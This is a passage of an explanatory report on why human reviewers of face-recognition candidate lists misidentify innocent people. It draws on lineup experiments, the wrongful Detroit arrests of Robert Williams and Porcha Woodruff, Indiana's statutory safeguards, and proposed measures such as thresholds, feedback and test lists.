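Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student judged six lineups, each for a different target. To learn a target's face, the student studied one photograph of him and then sorted eight others into two piles, four of the target and four of other men. Students could not continue until they had sorted the photographs correctly, which usually took one to five minutes.

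After a one-minute break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the target. Students could change an earlier answer but could not look at a photograph again. The five fillers for each target stayed the same throughout the experiment. They were the 21st to 25th most similar faces in a gallery of 5,000 photographs, excluding any with conspicuous scars or marks. The sixth photograph showed either the target or the top-ranked stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

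| Sixth photograph | Picked the target | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Rejected all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the look-alike from either smaller gallery, and both differences were statistically significant. They also picked him more than twice as often as the average filler beside him (8.5%). About two-thirds of the wrong choices in these lineups were still fillers, so the lineup gave an innocent suspect some protection, but much less than if students had been equally likely to pick any of the six faces.

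Students picked someone from 62.5% of the lineups containing a look-alike from the largest gallery and from 69.6% of those containing the target, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether a witness picks anyone is therefore weak evidence of whether the culprit is in the lineup.

Students picked the target 6.7 times as often as the look-alike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often as the one from the largest. In the earlier calculation, a face search pick had a 9.6% chance of being the culprit. If a witness picks the same person as the reviewer, that chance rises to 42% with the first ratio, but only to 22% with the second.

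Argueta and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. When students picked someone, their confidence averaged 7.5 if the target was present. If the target was absent, it averaged 5.8 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Confidence was reliably higher for the largest gallery than for the middle one, but not reliably higher than for the smallest. These figures are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. The averages also include choices of fillers, so they do not show how confident students were when they picked the look-alikes.

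### How far the result can be trusted

The main uncertainty is whether gallery size caused the change. Students picked the look-alike about as often with 5,000 photographs as with 500. The whole increase came with the largest gallery, which the researchers took from the later release of the photograph collection mentioned earlier, so differences between the releases may have contributed.

The experiment used only eight targets. All were Black men, because that group had the most photographs in the collection. Only six appeared with look-alikes from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually close look-alikes could account for much of the increase. The result may also differ for other groups.

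Part of the difference between galleries may also come from the mix of lineups with and without the target. The researchers ran the experiment in two phases with different students. In the first phase, two of each student's six lineups contained the target. In the second, none did, and only this phase included look-alikes from the largest gallery. The figures for the smaller galleries combine both phases. Students who had failed to find anyone in several lineups may have become more willing to pick someone, as some people do when they don't know that matches are rare.

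The paper also gives slightly different accuracy figures in two places. For example, the correct rejection rate for the smallest gallery is 58.7% in one and 59.6% in the other. The differences are one or two lineups per condition and do not affect the main result, which also held when the researchers left out lineups in which a student had changed an answer.

Unlike the students in the experiment, real witnesses may have seen the culprit only briefly and under stress, and they may wait days or months for a lineup instead of one minute. A weaker memory would probably make a guilty suspect harder to recognise, but the experiment cannot show how it would affect the choice of a look-alike. The researchers also noticed that students sometimes rejected genuine photographs of a target because his hair had changed, so a witness might choose an innocent person with the hairstyle they remember over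 the culprit.

The students also saw the software's top-ranked stranger, whereas police usually have a reviewer choose from a list. Argueta and colleagues doubt that a reviewer would remove the effect, because all the top candidates in a large gallery tend to resemble the probe. A reviewer might even strengthen the effect by discarding high-scoring faces that look wrong to a person and keeping the one that looks right. The witness is likely to find that face convincing for the same reasons.

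### Robert Williams

Two arrests by Detroit police show where people in real investigations could have rejected every face. In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran the search described earlier, in which one algorithm ranked an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams ninth. A press report in the AI Incident Database, which cites documents from Williams's lawsuit, confirms that the list had 243 photographs and adds that the person running the search judged Williams the best match. That person had passed over the eight faces the software ranked higher and could have rejected Williams's too.

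The rest of this account comes mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's allegations against the city and a detective. The report that reached the Detroit police named Williams but left out his similarity score and the other candidates, so a detective reading it could not tell that Williams had ranked ninth or how many other people the software had considered similar. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* confirms that the report began with a warning, in bold capitals, to treat the result as a lead and not as grounds for arrest.

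The detective put Williams's current licence photograph in a lineup with five others. A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but never viewed the lineup. The detective instead showed it to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams.

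The consultant had no memory of the thief that could have contradicted the search. She compared faces from the same footage, much as the first reviewer had, so her choice added little more than a second reviewer's agreement would. She had also already heard that there was a match to find. According to the complaint, the request for an arrest warrant included her identification of Williams but omitted that she had never seen the thief in person. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

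### Porcha Woodruff

In January 2023, a man in Detroit told police that he had spent several hours with a woman he didn't know before her companion stole his car at gunpoint. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), police ran a face search on a still from a petrol station video that showed a woman returning the victim's phone. The still was not in high definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

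The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to one, Porcha Woodruff. A crime analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it, so three people had a chance to reject her. The next day, police showed the victim a lineup that included Woodruff, and he picked her. He said he recognised her from the hours he had spent with the woman.

Unlike the consultant in the Williams case, this witness had met the person he was trying to identify. He could draw on more than the camera image, so his choice looked like strong support. But if an innocent woman looked enough like the culprit to convince three reviewers, she might well convince him too.

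Police arrested Woodruff two weeks after the lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and the investigating officer realised on seeing her that she could not be the woman in the video. A prosecutor's office and a magistrate had already approved the warrant, so Woodruff still spent most of the day in custody. A court dismissed the charges in March.

The police also had a clue to the woman's identity that did not depend on her face. The victim said she was called Trinidad, and a man whom police had found driving the stolen car gave the same name and said he was Facebook friends with her. A name from someone who knows the culprit can contradict the result of a face search, which a second person's opinion of the photographs usually cannot do.

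Both lineups used a different photograph from the one the software had matched. Argueta and colleagues describe both lineup pictures as outdated licence photographs, but the court records describe a current licence photograph of Williams and an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff. A different photograph can expose a chance resemblance, but in these cases the witness and the consultant still chose the person the software had matched.

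These facts do not show whether either culprit had a photograph in the gallery, so the first mistake may have been a false identification or a misidentification. The lineups are easier to classify. The only suspect in each was innocent, so the right answer was "none of these" unless a filler was the culprit.

Woodruff sued the investigating officer and lost in August 2025. The judge called the arrest and detention troubling but ruled that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked legal grounds for the arrest. The judge also ruled that the officer had no duty to investigate further when she did not know of evidence that cleared Woodruff. The court did not decide whether the face search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had not adopted the ACLU's argument on that point. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the lawyer planned to appeal.

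### Indiana's requirement for other evidence

Guidelines for the American Psychological Association, which Argueta and colleagues cite, recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup. The guidelines leave open whether a face search result counts as such evidence. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who identify a suspect with the technology may not hold a lineup without "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology", that supports a belief in the suspect's guilt. Argueta and colleagues date the law to 2026, but the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 July 2025.

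The rule prohibits the simplest route from a wrong pick to an arrest, in which a search produces a name and a witness then appears to confirm it. By the plaintiffs' accounts, the rule would have blocked both Detroit lineups. The ACLU's brief says only the search and the lineup tied Woodruff to the crime, and the complaint describes no evidence other than the search against Williams before his lineup.

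The section sets no minimum strength for the other evidence, so how much the rule prevents in other cases depends on what counts as evidence. The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) shows that a committee weakened the wording by replacing a required basis "independent of" the technology with other evidence "in addition to" it. By contrast, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, the settlement of Williams's lawsuit requires "independent and reliable evidence" before Detroit police hold a lineup based on a face search.

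The difference could matter if a second reviewer agrees with the first, because a detective might call that agreement additional evidence even though it rests on the same photographs. A court might well reject that argument, but the word "independent" would have settled the question.

Even independent evidence may be weak. In the earlier example, learning that the suspect lived in the same city raised the chance that a pick was correct from 9.6% to 24%. If a witness then chose the suspect from a lineup, the chance would rise to only 46%, assuming the students' results for the largest gallery applied. If phone records placed the suspect near the scene, the chance would be 89% before the lineup and 96% after the witness chose the suspect.

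The Indiana Code also requires the suspect's photograph in a lineup to be recent, which would probably have ruled out Woodruff's eight-year-old mugshot. Police must tell witnesses that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup and that they don't have to identify anyone. If following the procedures is impossible or impracticable, police may use an alternative that the state's law enforcement training board has approved. A breach does not automatically exclude the identification from a trial, but the Code allows a defendant to use the breach to argue that the witness was mistaken.

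The restriction on face searches applies only to lineups, so it does not stop a reviewer from choosing the wrong candidate or police from seeking a warrant without a lineup. The Indiana Code defines a photo lineup as showing a witness "an array of photographs", so it is unclear whether the restriction covers an officer who shows a witness a single photograph. A separate section covers officers who ask a witness to look at someone in person shortly after a crime. It generally requires a video recording, but it does not require other evidence if a face search led police to the person.

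## Making it possible to answer "none of these"

Indiana's rule takes effect only after a reviewer has chosen someone. An agency can act earlier by giving reviewers fewer target-absent lists, or by making it easier for them to reject every candidate on such a list. It can also choose its reviewers more carefully and check their work. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who review candidate lists, so much of the evidence comes from tests of software or from experiments with pairs of faces.

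### Returning no candidates

A high enough threshold produces the answer "none of these" before a reviewer sees any faces, but it also loses some true matches. The National Physical Laboratory measured both effects in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report on the algorithm used for Britain's police database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people outside it. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9 on the algorithm's scale, none of the searches for people outside the gallery returned anyone, but the algorithm found only 91.9% of the people in the gallery.

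Suppose an agency runs 1,000 such searches, 100 of them for people in the gallery. Without a threshold, reviewers get 1,000 lists, 900 containing only strangers. With the threshold, they get 92 lists, all of which include the right person. If reviewers recognise half of the targets they see, they find 46 people instead of 50, but they no longer review lists without the target, where any identification would be false.

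Real searches would not go so well. The test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and poorer images would push more true matches below the threshold. The national gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If one in 10,000 searches for people not in the test gallery would return a stranger, the simple model described earlier predicts a rate of about one in 100 for the national gallery. A test of 3,914 searches is too small to detect the lower rate reliably.

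A single threshold also affects groups differently. The National Physical Laboratory found that at a looser threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned someone 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated these errors in the test, but the algorithm then found 98% of the Asian people in the gallery, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

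Thresholds cause more misses in very large galleries. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) updates the NIST results for 12 million people described earlier. With the same limit of one false result per 1,000 out-of-gallery searches, the two best algorithms missed between 4% and 7% of the people in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 10%. Software has improved since 2020, but some strangers will score highly with any algorithm. Twins, for example, often passed even this strict threshold.

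Police forces may also resist a stricter threshold. When Britain briefly tried one in 2024, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

### Shortening the list

A shorter list gives reviewers fewer strangers to compare with the probe. Heyer and colleagues found that people made fewer false alarms and more hits when they had fewer than 100 faces to search. With good photographs, an agency may lose very little by shortening its lists. In the British test, the algorithm ranked two of the three people who weren't first in second place, and it could not process the third person's photograph. A list of two would therefore have included everyone that a list of 200 could have.

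Poor photographs make short lists riskier, because the right person is more likely to rank too low to be included. A short list also still contains candidates when the right person is not in the gallery. A list of two, for example, then shows the reviewer the two strangers whom the software rates as most similar to the probe. The reviewer avoids a long and tiring search but still has to reject the most convincing look-alikes.

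### Checking the top candidate's other photographs

A newer method, from a 2025 paper by Bhatta and colleagues, estimates whether the person in the probe is in the gallery. It builds on the clue mentioned earlier, that other photographs of the top-ranked person tend to rank near the top if that person is the target, and much lower if not.

The software runs an ordinary search and records who ranked first. It then looks up the ranks of three more photographs of that person. In one search these might be 2, 3 and 6, and in another 48, 310 and 1,900. A small neural network classifies the search as in-gallery or out-of-gallery using only these three numbers, without the faces or their similarity scores.

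To train the network, the researchers chose people with at least five photographs. They used each person's most recent photograph as the probe and put four others in the gallery. They ran the search once with those four photographs in the gallery and once without them, so that the top match had to be a stranger. Each person therefore provided one example of each kind. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Because wrong matches rarely cross demographic groups, they searched only among people of the same sex and race as the person in the probe.

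With sharp probes, the method classified between 87.8% and 98.6% of searches correctly in the main collection of photographs, depending on the recognition model and the demographic group. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers also tested a second collection, which included people wearing sunglasses, and deliberately reduced the quality of some probes. The table shows the accuracy for white men with four recognition models. FaceNet is the oldest, and AdaFace and TransFace performed best on poor-quality images.

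| Probe | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 94% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Blurred | 72% | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| Low resolution (28 × 28 pixels) | 50% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Sunglasses | 75% | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Simulated air turbulence | 83% | 85% | 96% | 96% |

Results for white women were within five percentage points of these. Each figure comes from only about 200 searches, so small differences between them mean little. The method needs a good recognition model. With FaceNet and low-resolution probes, even the right person's other photographs were scattered through the ranking, and the network did no better than guessing.

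The good results with poor probes may be hard to reproduce in casework. The researchers trained a separate network on each kind of damage, such as blur. A security camera image may be blurred, dark and taken from above at once. An agency would have to know which network to use or train one on images like its own.

Bhatta and colleagues also compared their method with a threshold, using sharp photographs of Black men. Their method classified 97.7% of searches correctly and the threshold 71.4%. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers set the threshold strictly enough to accept a stranger in only one search in 10,000. If the threshold performed that way in the test, almost all of its errors were missed targets, and it rejected about 57% of the people who were in the gallery. A looser threshold would probably have scored better. Another technique, which merges several gallery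 photographs into a single score, classified 87.1% of searches correctly with sharp photographs but slightly outperformed the new method at low resolution (93.5% against 93.3%).

As in many of the experiments on people, half of the test searches were for people in the gallery. Suppose the method makes errors on 3% of each kind of search, and only 100 of 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery. It then correctly labels 97 of those 100 as in-gallery, but it also gives that label to 27 of the other 900. If reviewers see only the searches labeled in-gallery, the share that are for people in the gallery rises from 10% to 78%, but reviewers never see three of the searches for people who are there. If only one search in 400 is for someone in the gallery, the same error rates raise that share only to about 7.5%.

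The biggest practical obstacle is having too few photographs of each person in the gallery. The method needs at least one photograph of the top-ranked person besides the one that matched, and its accuracy levelled off with three. Bhatta and colleagues point out that NIST's test collection had 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, but that averages only about two each. The British test gallery had about 180,000 police photographs of 116,000 people, so at least 45% of those people had only one, and the method cannot be used when one of them ranks first.

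Larger galleries may also weaken the method. Its tests used at most a few thousand people at a time, and a gallery of millions may contain a stranger who resembles the target in every photograph. An identical twin would probably pass the check. The researchers have not tested whether reviewers make fewer false identifications when they see the network's result. If the network wrongly reports that the target is in the gallery, reviewers might be more willing to choose a candidate.

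A reviewer can look for the same clue without a neural network. In the Robert Williams case, his current licence photograph was missing from the candidate list. This was a reason to doubt the match, although it would not have ruled him out, because the probe was so poor.

### Telling reviewers whether they were right

When a list does reach a reviewer, feedback on earlier decisions could affect the next decision. Weatherford and colleagues varied feedback in the second and third of their experiments on rare false identity documents, one with 83 students and the other with 85. Each student judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. Some students received feedback after every answer, some only after a mistake and some not at all.

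Feedback did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment. It made students better at judging the common kind of pair and worse at judging the rare kind. Without feedback, the share of mismatches did not reliably affect the students' decision criterion in the second experiment, and in the third it had a weaker effect than it did with feedback.

Feedback may make the rare impostor even harder for a guard checking documents to catch. In a face search with few true matches, the same shift would mean fewer false identifications and more misses. Feedback may therefore help reviewers answer "none of these" without making them better at telling faces apart. The evidence is thin, since each of the nine combinations of feedback and prevalence had only about nine students. Weatherford and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which feedback did improve face matching.

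Reviewers may also hear about only some of their mistakes. A document checker who wrongly rejects a genuine card finds out when its owner produces other identification, but may never learn about an impostor who got through. In a police search, a detective may discover a wrong pick by checking the person's movements, but if a reviewer overlooks the suspect and answers "none of these", the case may stay unsolved. Feedback from casework could therefore make reviewers more cautious without showing how many people they have missed.

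In the experiments described earlier, letting people reconsider their answers or having them rate facial features first did not remove the effect of rarity either.

### Giving reviewers the algorithm's opinion

An agency could also show reviewers how strongly the software supports a match. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), by Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, tested two ways of presenting an algorithm's output. Participants judged 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of them mismatched. They rated each pair once on their own and again after seeing the algorithm's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and was told that 0.5 or more meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told both groups that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9%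 accurate in earlier tests.

Both kinds of advice improved participants' ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. The algorithm was right about every pair, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%, but nobody did.

People who saw only the algorithm's verdicts were more inclined to answer "same person" than people who saw its scores, even when they rated a pair before seeing the verdict on it, and this led to more errors on mismatches. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when a score was close to 0.5, which meant the algorithm was nearly undecided, while those who saw verdicts changed theirs by similar amounts whether the algorithm was nearly certain or nearly undecided. The researchers therefore recommend always showing the score.

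Another 111 people judged the same pairs without an algorithm. The verdict group was not reliably more inclined than these people to call a pair a match, and the score group was less inclined. This complicates the claim that verdicts cause bias, because the scores may have reduced a bias that people already had from seeing mostly matching pairs.

The advice in the experiment was always right, so the experiment could not show what happens when it is wrong. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier experiments that did include wrong advice. Fysh and Bindemann found that people were more accurate when the algorithm's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, told participants exactly how accurate their algorithm was and reversed its answers on some of the pairs closest to its threshold. Across five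 experiments, most people did better with an algorithm that was over 90% accurate than without one. But they failed to catch some of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers, so people and algorithm together did much worse than the algorithm alone.

These results apply only partly to candidate lists. A wrong "match" verdict would probably make a stranger on a list more convincing, as it does in a pair. But Mueller and colleagues made mismatches rare, while in many face searches matches are rare. A steady run of correct verdicts in those searches would therefore make a reviewer more inclined to answer "different person". Reviewers can also compare the candidates on a list with one another, and the highest score may look impressive simply because it is the highest.

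The advice to show similarity scores has less support for candidate lists than for pairs of faces. In the experiment by Naser and colleagues, similarity percentages had no significant effect on false identifications. Participants in the pair experiment knew what score counted as a match, whereas a reviewer can't tell from a percentage alone whether the best face on a list is similar enough. A warning that the target is probably absent, based on a threshold or on the ranks of other photographs, would address the problem more directly, but it needs testing with reviewers.

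### Choosing people who can reject a list

Some agencies recruit super-recognisers to compare faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes how an Australian police force chose them. About 1,600 officers completed three online tests, and 38 of the best then took ten more in a laboratory. The researchers compared a weak rule, which required a high average score, with a strict one, which required a high score on all three tests. Fewer than one officer in 100 met the strict rule, and 11 of those who did took the laboratory tests.

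One laboratory test was the candidate-list task that White and colleagues had given to passport staff. Half of the lists contained the target. The strict group answered correctly on 73.4% of lists, and the full group of 38, which included the strict group, scored 65.4%. Both scores were well above those of students and did not differ significantly from those of professional examiners.

The 73.4% combines hits with correct rejections, so it does not show how often the strict group chose a stranger. The group could have reached that score by finding the target on every target-present list and making false identifications on about 53% of target-absent lists, or by never making a false identification and finding the target on only about 47% of target-present lists. Neither extreme is likely, but an agency worried about target-absent lists needs to know where its staff fall between them.

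The screening tests could also favour the wrong skill. In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, participants choose which of three faces they have learned, and one of the three is always right, so someone could do very well without ever having to reject every face. The Glasgow Face Matching Test includes pairs of different people, but it has no lists. Adding target-absent lists to the selection process would directly test the ability to reject every candidate.

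Dunn and colleagues found other reasons to keep testing people after selection. Twelve of the 38 people selected fell below the selection standard on both memory and matching in the laboratory, although most of them still did better than average. The researchers also refer to separate work in which super-recognisers made more high-confidence errors than examiners. But super-recognisers were more accurate than examiners when given only two seconds to compare two faces. That could be useful in an office that checks dozens of lists a day, provided that working quickly does not lead to false identifications.

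### Mixing test lists into daily work

An agency cannot calculate its reviewers' error rates from casework if it doesn't know which lists contain the target. White and colleagues argue that tests of software alone leave out the errors of the people who use it. One proposal is to insert lists with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary queue. Bhatta and colleagues ran two searches for each person, and an agency could build its lists the same way. It would take someone with several photographs in the gallery, use one as the probe, and search once with the others in place and once with them removed.

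The agency needs both target-present and target-absent lists, because a reviewer who always answered "none of these" would get a perfect score on target-absent lists alone. It also needs a fair number of each, because even if a reviewer makes false identifications on 10 of 100 target-absent test lists, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

Inserting target-present test lists can change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. Suppose a passport reviewer checks 60 lists a day, and one in 400 contains a match. If the agency adds one target-present and one target-absent test list a day, the share of lists with a match rises from 0.25% to about 1.9%, and about seven of every eight matches the reviewer sees are tests. A reviewer who notices that matches have become more common may accept a weaker resemblance. That would help find real duplicates but could also cause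 more false identifications on real lists.

Target-absent test lists barely change what a reviewer expects, because nearly all ordinary lists are target-absent anyway. An agency can therefore use them to measure each reviewer's false identification rate. Hit rates take longer to measure. Even inserting one known match for every 400 lists would double the prevalence of matches, and at that rate one reviewer would need almost three years to see 100 of them. An office with 24 reviewers could collect 100 results in about six weeks, but these would give a hit rate only for the office as a whole.

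Test lists have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will treat them differently. The system must also prevent a wrong answer on a test from becoming a real lead against the person chosen. A list that the agency believes to be target-absent may still contain the target, because large galleries include some people under more than one identity, as Grother and colleagues note. A reviewer who selects a candidate from such a list may therefore have found a clerical error or a fraud.

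### Recording a rejection as a result

Reviewers may be reluctant to reject every face if their employer treats a search without a lead as a failure. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner judged police face searches to be of limited overall effectiveness because so few produced a potential match. This is a fair point about how much the searches help investigations, but the low number of matches would be a misleading measure of the reviewers' work because many of their rejections may have been correct.

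Some police forces already publish or report figures that let the public work out how many searches ended without a lead. Detroit's rules, for example, require weekly reports to the police oversight board on how officers use the software, according to BridgeDetroit. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy updated that February, says the process "may generate investigative leads" through automated comparison and human analysis, which allows for a search that generates none.

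A search may produce no lead because the software returned no candidates, the reviewer rejected all of them, or the probe was too poor for a decision. If an agency counts these cases separately, it can see whether a reviewer almost never rejects a whole list, and whether a change in its leads came from the threshold or from the reviewers. It would still need test lists to find out whether the rejections were correct.
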